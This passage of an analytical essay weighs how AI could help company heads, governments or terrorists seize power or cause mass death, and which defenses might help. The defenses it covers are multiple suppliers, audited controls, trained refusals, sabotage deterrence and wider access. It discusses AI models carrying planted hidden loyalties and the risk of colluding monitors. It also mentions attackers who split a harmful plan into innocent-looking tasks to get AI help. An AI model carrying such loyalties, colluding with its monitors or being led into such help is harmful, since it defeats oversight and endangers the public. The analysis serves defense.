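If several companies have AI of about the same strength, no company head has exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI can't compromise all of those systems.

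Suppose an army buys equal numbers of robots from three suppliers, and each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having planted a hidden loyalty in its robots. There is only a 0.1% chance that all three have done so, but a 27% chance that at least one has, compared with 10% with a single supplier. Using three suppliers therefore helps only if the other robots can stop the disloyal third.

Having more leading developers also gives thieves more places to steal from. A bigger problem is that developers in one country are all subject to the same government, which can restrict their models, as the export controls on Anthropic showed. A president willing to break the law might take over several companies at once, so competition between domestic developers is a better check on company heads than on governments.

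### Divided control inside companies

A company can require several people to approve any use of an unrestricted model, keep logs that no single person can delete, and let outsiders audit its training. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in secret, and not to let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

AI systems could do much of the monitoring. Barak thinks today's models usually fail by misunderstanding a task or completing it the wrong way, and he sees no sign that they secretly pursue long-term goals of their own. If he's right, one model can watch another without much risk that the two will collude. But this reasoning doesn't apply if someone has given both models the same hidden loyalty.

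The company's head may also be able to dismiss the auditors, appoint friendly approvers and withdraw the promises. These controls would be stronger if removing them required an outsider's consent, or if a regulator received a copy of the logs in real time. The government that employs the regulator could still misuse the systems.

### Models that refuse and people who check

Developers could train every version of a model to refuse to help with a coup, including the versions that governments and the developers' own staff use. This would bring back some of the refusals that disappear when AI replaces people.

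Barak wants models to have good character but thinks relying on it to prevent a seizure of power is bound to fail. Models would need more freedom to defy their users than he is willing to give them. He believes Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance improved civil liberties, but he would not want an AI system to decide for itself to leak secrets. A model in a classified network also can't read the news or talk to a neighbor to find out whether its orders are part of a power grab. He expects strong pressure to give armed forces models that refuse less, because they need predictable systems.

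These objections are stronger against a model that leaks or sabotages than against one that only declines to act. A model needs little context to recognize that it should not fire on the legislature. But a careful plotter could divide most of the plan into tasks that look legitimate, as the GTG-1002 hackers did with Claude.

Barak would rather give strong AI to the people who oversee governments. He thinks courts and legislatures have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive branch and may be unable to restrain a government that acts at the speed of AI. He wants the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models too.

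AI could be very good at this work. If a ministry released ten million pages, a reporter reading 300 a day would need 91 years to finish, but many copies of an AI system could split the pages up. Barak adds that an AI monitor could see more classified material than any human could, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

Overseers also need laws to enforce. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was disloyal. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent such abuses.

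But a court's AI can't read files that a ministry refuses to hand over, and the court has to make sure that its AI isn't secretly loyal to the company or government under investigation. A president whose police are obedient machines can also ignore the court's rulings, so oversight is most useful early, while the president still needs people who might side with the court.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

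Rival states might be able to restrain a foreign government that is about to gain a decisive lead, even though courts cannot. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which it compares to mutually assured destruction. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that might let it dominate them, which discourages it from starting one. The sabotage could escalate from secret interference to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centers. The paper presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers and suggests ways to keep it stable.

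The plan depends on states seeing what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies who count chips and data centers could miss an important new algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior US officials said its success had surprised them.

A false alarm could start a war. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Suppose the rival has a dangerous project in 1% of intelligence reviews, and analysts raise the alarm in 90% of those cases and 5% of the harmless ones. About 85% of their alarms would be false.

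According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sabotage would probably only delay a project. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can restore an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have damaged. If a project needed 12 more months and an attack every three months destroyed two months' work, it would still finish after 30 months. Sabotage would stop it only if each attack undid all the progress since the last one.

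States also have to agree on what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thinks this research would take months to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to respond. MIRI replies that the research might go much faster, and that a state could approach this line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. MIRI prefers earlier limits, on advanced chip production or on the concentration of computing power in data centers, because they would be easier to monitor. These limits would also delay some of AI's benefits.

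In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer MAIM's critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, it makes sense to plan for that and reduce the chance of a mistake. But their argument doesn't show that the threats would succeed.

Other strategists would rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the systems that support AI development more resilient, partly to deter conflict. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. A resilient state has less reason to panic over an uncertain report about a rival. But resilience may not be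 enough if the rival's lead keeps growing, and restraint depends on both sides keeping their word.

### Restricting or spreading access

Deterrence by sabotage also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet insecure enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out.

Deciding who should have access to strong AI involves a similar conflict. Keeping it from terrorists concentrates power in a few companies and governments, but spreading it gives more people the means to cause mass death. Ngo notes that people who worry most about small groups tend to fear decentralized AI, while those who worry about large actors tend to fear centralized AI.

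Amodei wants democracies to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, and he hopes a coalition of democracies with the strongest AI could contain autocracies. This would reduce the danger he ranks first, but anyone who seized power in the coalition's leading country would inherit its advantage. He ranks abuse by democratic governments second, so he also wants strict limits on what democracies do with AI at home, including a ban on using it for mass surveillance or propaganda.

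Barak rejects both extremes and favors narrow restrictions, each aimed at a specific, measurable risk. One way to apply this is to ask whether a single holder of a capability could cause a disaster even if everyone else had it too. That is probably true of designing a pandemic virus, so each additional holder adds to the danger. Military planning is dangerous mostly when one side is far better at it than the others, so more holders can make everyone safer.

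That would mean restricting help with dangerous viruses while spreading tools for cyberdefense, legal research and auditing governments. But one general model may be able to do all of these things, and its developer can block the dangerous uses only while the developer controls the model.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing the strongest systems with several independent groups. Courts, legislatures and allied governments could use them through monitored accounts, without the developer publishing the systems' parameters. This would spread power without helping terrorists much, but the developer, or a president giving it orders, could close the accounts on the day of a coup.

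An open-weight model on a court's own computers would keep working. It would be some months behind the best closed models, but that might be close enough to help the court expose a plot. But a terrorist group could also download the same model.

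## Put four misusers through the whole test

The same open-weight model can help a court expose a coup and help a terrorist plan an attack, so we have to judge each misuser separately. The four cases below are invented, and the same five questions apply to each: what the misuser wants, what they have, how long any lead lasts, whether attack or defense has the advantage, and whether defenders will act. Destruction here means killing at least a million people. The verdicts are for late 2026 and rest on judgment rather than measurement.

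### A lone attacker with an open-weight model

Suppose someone with a biology degree and modest savings downloads the best open-weight model and removes its refusals. One person has no realistic way to rule the world, so assume the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible. The attacker has almost no resources besides the model, and defenders have had equally good AI for several months.

Those months protect a company that used them to patch its software, but they do much less against a virus, because few buildings have clean air and few workers have good masks. The attacker's main obstacle is the laboratory work. The police may never hear of the attacker unless something such as a suspicious DNA order gives the plan away.

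*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much AI could add to the risk from individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti's model multiplies the number of people at each level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share whom defenders would fail to stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.

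In Righetti's main AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and can help write a satisfactory attack plan. The number of people who could do the work rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people have less training and he thinks they are less likely to try. He assumes about three in ten million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try each year, compared with fewer than one in ten million other science graduates.

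These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and 11 experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median estimate of 0.6%. The 2025 laboratory trial didn't show that AI gives novices as much help as the scenario assumes, so the scenario describes a possible future model.

Any one attacker of this kind would almost certainly fail. But if all of them together posed a 1% risk of causing an epidemic each year, the chance of at least one epidemic within ten years would be about 10%.

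### A state-backed group with stolen weights

Now suppose that 200 committed people have $50 million, a guarded laboratory in a friendly country and a stolen copy of a leading closed model. They want to cause mass death. Their sponsor probably wants a weapon to threaten its enemies with, and may not know what the group intends.

On the day of the theft, the group's model is as good as anyone's. If the length of tasks that leading systems can do doubles every four months, a year later the best system can do tasks eight times as long as the stolen copy can. The group also has far less computing power than the defenders. It therefore has almost no chance of ruling the world, unless its sponsor is a leading AI state.

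Destruction is a much more realistic aim. The group can make its own DNA, and it combines Aum Shinrikyo's willingness to kill with some of the protection the Soviet weapons program had. The stolen model would help, but the laboratory and the years of undisturbed work might help more.

Other governments might discover the program and threaten the sponsor, although the Soviet Union hid the size of its program for years. The sponsor also has a strong reason to intervene, since a contagious virus would kill its own people. The group's chances therefore depend heavily on whether it can deceive its sponsor.

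### The head of a leading AI company

A company head has a lot to lose from mass death, so they would more plausibly seek power. The one in this example controls a fifth of the world's AI computing power and has models that refuse nothing. Rivals are normally only a few months behind, but the gap could widen if the company's AI did most of its research.

If an army's or a bank's defenses run on a model that is secretly loyal to the company, the company head doesn't have to break through them. The premise that the defenders' AI is aligned therefore decides this case. If it holds, the company head still faces rivals with similar models, a government that can make arrests, and employees who may talk.

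The faults that AI agents showed in 2026 would also hinder a plotter, because a model that strays from its instructions could expose the plan with one strange action. A coup by a company head in 2026 would probably fail, but failure would be less certain if models became more reliable while one company gained a large lead over the others.

If the company head wanted to cause destruction, an unrestricted model would give them good advice on making a virus. They would still need a laboratory and skilled helpers, and few people in that position would want to make a virus.

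### The government of a leading AI state

A government that wants permanent power already has police, soldiers, data centers and the authority to give orders to AI companies. It may have an enormous lead over its own citizens, especially if courts and legislatures are slow to adopt AI. Replacing officials and soldiers with obedient machines would remove many of the people who might refuse its orders. Voters, the press and the remaining officials would then have to be the defenders, because foreign governments are unlikely to risk a war over another country's constitution.

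Ruling the rest of the world is much harder, because other states have their own AI and some have nuclear weapons. A leading state would need to gain and keep an advantage large enough to prevent retaliation. That is unlikely without a runaway lead, but none of the other three misusers has a better chance.

The government could also cause destruction by trying to dominate and failing. Nuclear states can already kill many millions of people without AI, and a war would leave less for everyone, which contradicts the premise that one side's loss is the other's gain. Giving both sides better AI might even make war more likely if one side came to believe a first strike would work.

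### The four verdicts

| Misuser | Domination | What decides it | Destruction | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker with an open-weight model | Practically impossible | Defenders hold nearly all the resources | Very unlikely for one person, but serious across many | Attack has the advantage in biology |
| State-backed group with stolen weights | Very unlikely | Defenders have more computing power, and their lead grows back | The highest chance per attempt of the three non-government cases | Attack has the advantage in biology, unless the sponsor intervenes |
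| Head of a leading AI company | Unlikely now, plausible with a large lead | Whether the defenders' AI is loyal to them | Unlikely | Motive |
| Government of a leading AI state | Unlikely worldwide, much easier at home | Whether defenders still hold most of the resources | Possible, mainly through war | The total is not fixed, and fear of retaliation may fail |

### All at once or any one

Domination usually requires several things to go right. Suppose, for illustration, that the company head needs five: a large lead, hidden loyalties in other people's systems, silence from colleagues, a source of armed force, and no effective response from other states. If each has an independent 30% chance, the chance of getting all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

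Only one of many attempts at destruction has to succeed. If 1,000 attackers each try once, with an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. This figure is also only illustrative, and it depends heavily on the number of attempts. Biological attacks have been very rare so far, and 20 attempts at the same odds would give only about a 2% chance of at least one success.

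Both calculations are misleading if the events depend on one another, as they usually do. A company head with a large lead would find it easier to plant hidden loyalties, acquire weapons and discourage other states from responding. Suppose that each of the other four conditions has an 80% chance if the lead exists and about a 9% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of getting all five is about 0.3 × 0.8^4, or 12%, which is about 50 times the 0.24% chance if the events were independent. Dependence can also work against the plotter. Buying thousands of armed robots makes it harder to keep the plan quiet, which could push the chance below 0.24%.

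Attempts at destruction can also succeed or fail for a shared reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of virus works at all. If it does, each of the 1,000 attackers has a 1% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each attacker's chance is still 0.1% on average, but the chance of at least one success is 10%, down from 63% if the attempts were independent. The expected number of successful attacks is one in both cases, but with the shared cause there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about ten.

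The coup's probability has risen from 0.24% to 12%, and the probability that at least one attack succeeds has fallen from 63% to 10%, although the individual probabilities are unchanged. The contrast between the two forms is therefore a poor guide to which outcome is likelier, but it is more useful for choosing defenses. Defenders can stop the coup by reliably blocking any one of its five conditions, while preventing half of 1,000 independent attacks only lowers the risk from 63% to 39%. If the attacks share a weakness, such as relying on unfiltered air, fixing that weakness can stop them all.

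### What published forecasts add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%.

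The respondents then reconsidered the question under 13 assumptions about AI's abilities. If AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers kept models closed and hard to jailbreak and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

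Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the virologists, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Read literally, the survey would then imply a risk of 1.5%. Yet when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was still 0.3%. Different people took part, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but the second group apparently didn't think a model's test score had made an epidemic five times as likely.

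The second group also disagreed widely. A quarter gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. After they learned that AI hadn't measurably helped novices in the laboratory trial, the median fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked about an imaginary future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median was 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory therefore only slightly more than doubled the forecast risk, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several obstacles. These forecasts include accidental releases, so the risk from deliberate misuse must be smaller.

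In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. He explained these figures on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *#72*). The AI estimate combines a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. For pandemics, he considered military programs and cults that want to kill everyone, and noted that the cults have far fewer resources.

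These figures support the usual ranking, but they differ only by a factor of three and are Ord's own judgments. *Exaggerating the risks part 13* argues that Ord gives too little support for his pandemic estimate in *The Precipice*. It also notes that many of the estimates in earlier work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie are orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists.

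In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said none of his main estimates had "moved that far". He saw no clear rise or fall in the risk from pandemics or AI. He welcomed faster vaccines, sequencing and cleaner air, but was disappointed by how little governments had spent on preparing for the next pandemic. He also worried that language models would let more people make a dangerous virus. The talk predates the models and incidents of 2026.

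The two sets of figures measure different things. A risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths that stayed at 0.3% a year would add up to about 26% over a century. That is consistent with an estimate of 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe, because 100,000 deaths is about one person in 80,000 and civilization would survive it.

They also rest on different assumptions about defenders. The Forecasting Research Institute's 0.4% is conditional on both safeguards being in force, but not on masks, clean air or faster vaccines. A lone attacker with an open-weight model avoids the first safeguard, and the state-backed group avoids both. Righetti assumes that defenders would stop between a third and two thirds of capable attackers, depending on their training, and that one in five of the remaining attacks would start an epidemic. He leaves out state programs.

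Ord assumes that people will respond as the dangers become obvious. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate of the risk from all causes, 1 in 6, would be about 1 in 3 if the world kept mostly ignoring these dangers. Lowering his 1 in 30 because defenders will act therefore counts some of the same defense twice.

### Common errors

Giving all misusers a single probability is a common error. If 95 of 100 misusers are lone attackers with no chance of ruling the world, and the other five are powerful insiders with an independent 10% chance each, the average chance is only 0.5%, but the chance that at least one insider succeeds is 41%.

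Another is to count only domination, or only permanent outcomes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* divides the risk from AGI by cause and by whether the world could recover.

| Outcome | Loss of control | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% |

One team judges that unrecoverable outcomes are about as likely to come from loss of control as from other causes. When recoverable catastrophes are included, it judges the other causes nearly twice as likely as loss of control. Those other causes include nuclear war that AI makes more likely or more severe, so the estimates don't measure misuse alone. Even so, a person using them could rank misaligned AI level with everything else or well below it, depending on which outcomes they count.

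People also tend to credit defenders with protection they haven't fully installed. If a filter stops 90% of infections in any building that has one, and one building in ten has one, the filters prevent only about 9% of infections across otherwise similar buildings. The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey aren't fully in place either. Capable open-weight models are already public, and the new US screening policy covers only researchers with federal funding. If AI gave half of all non-experts the ability to make influenza virus tomorrow, the experts' 1.25% estimate would be a better guide than their 0.4% estimate, which assumes the safeguards are in place.
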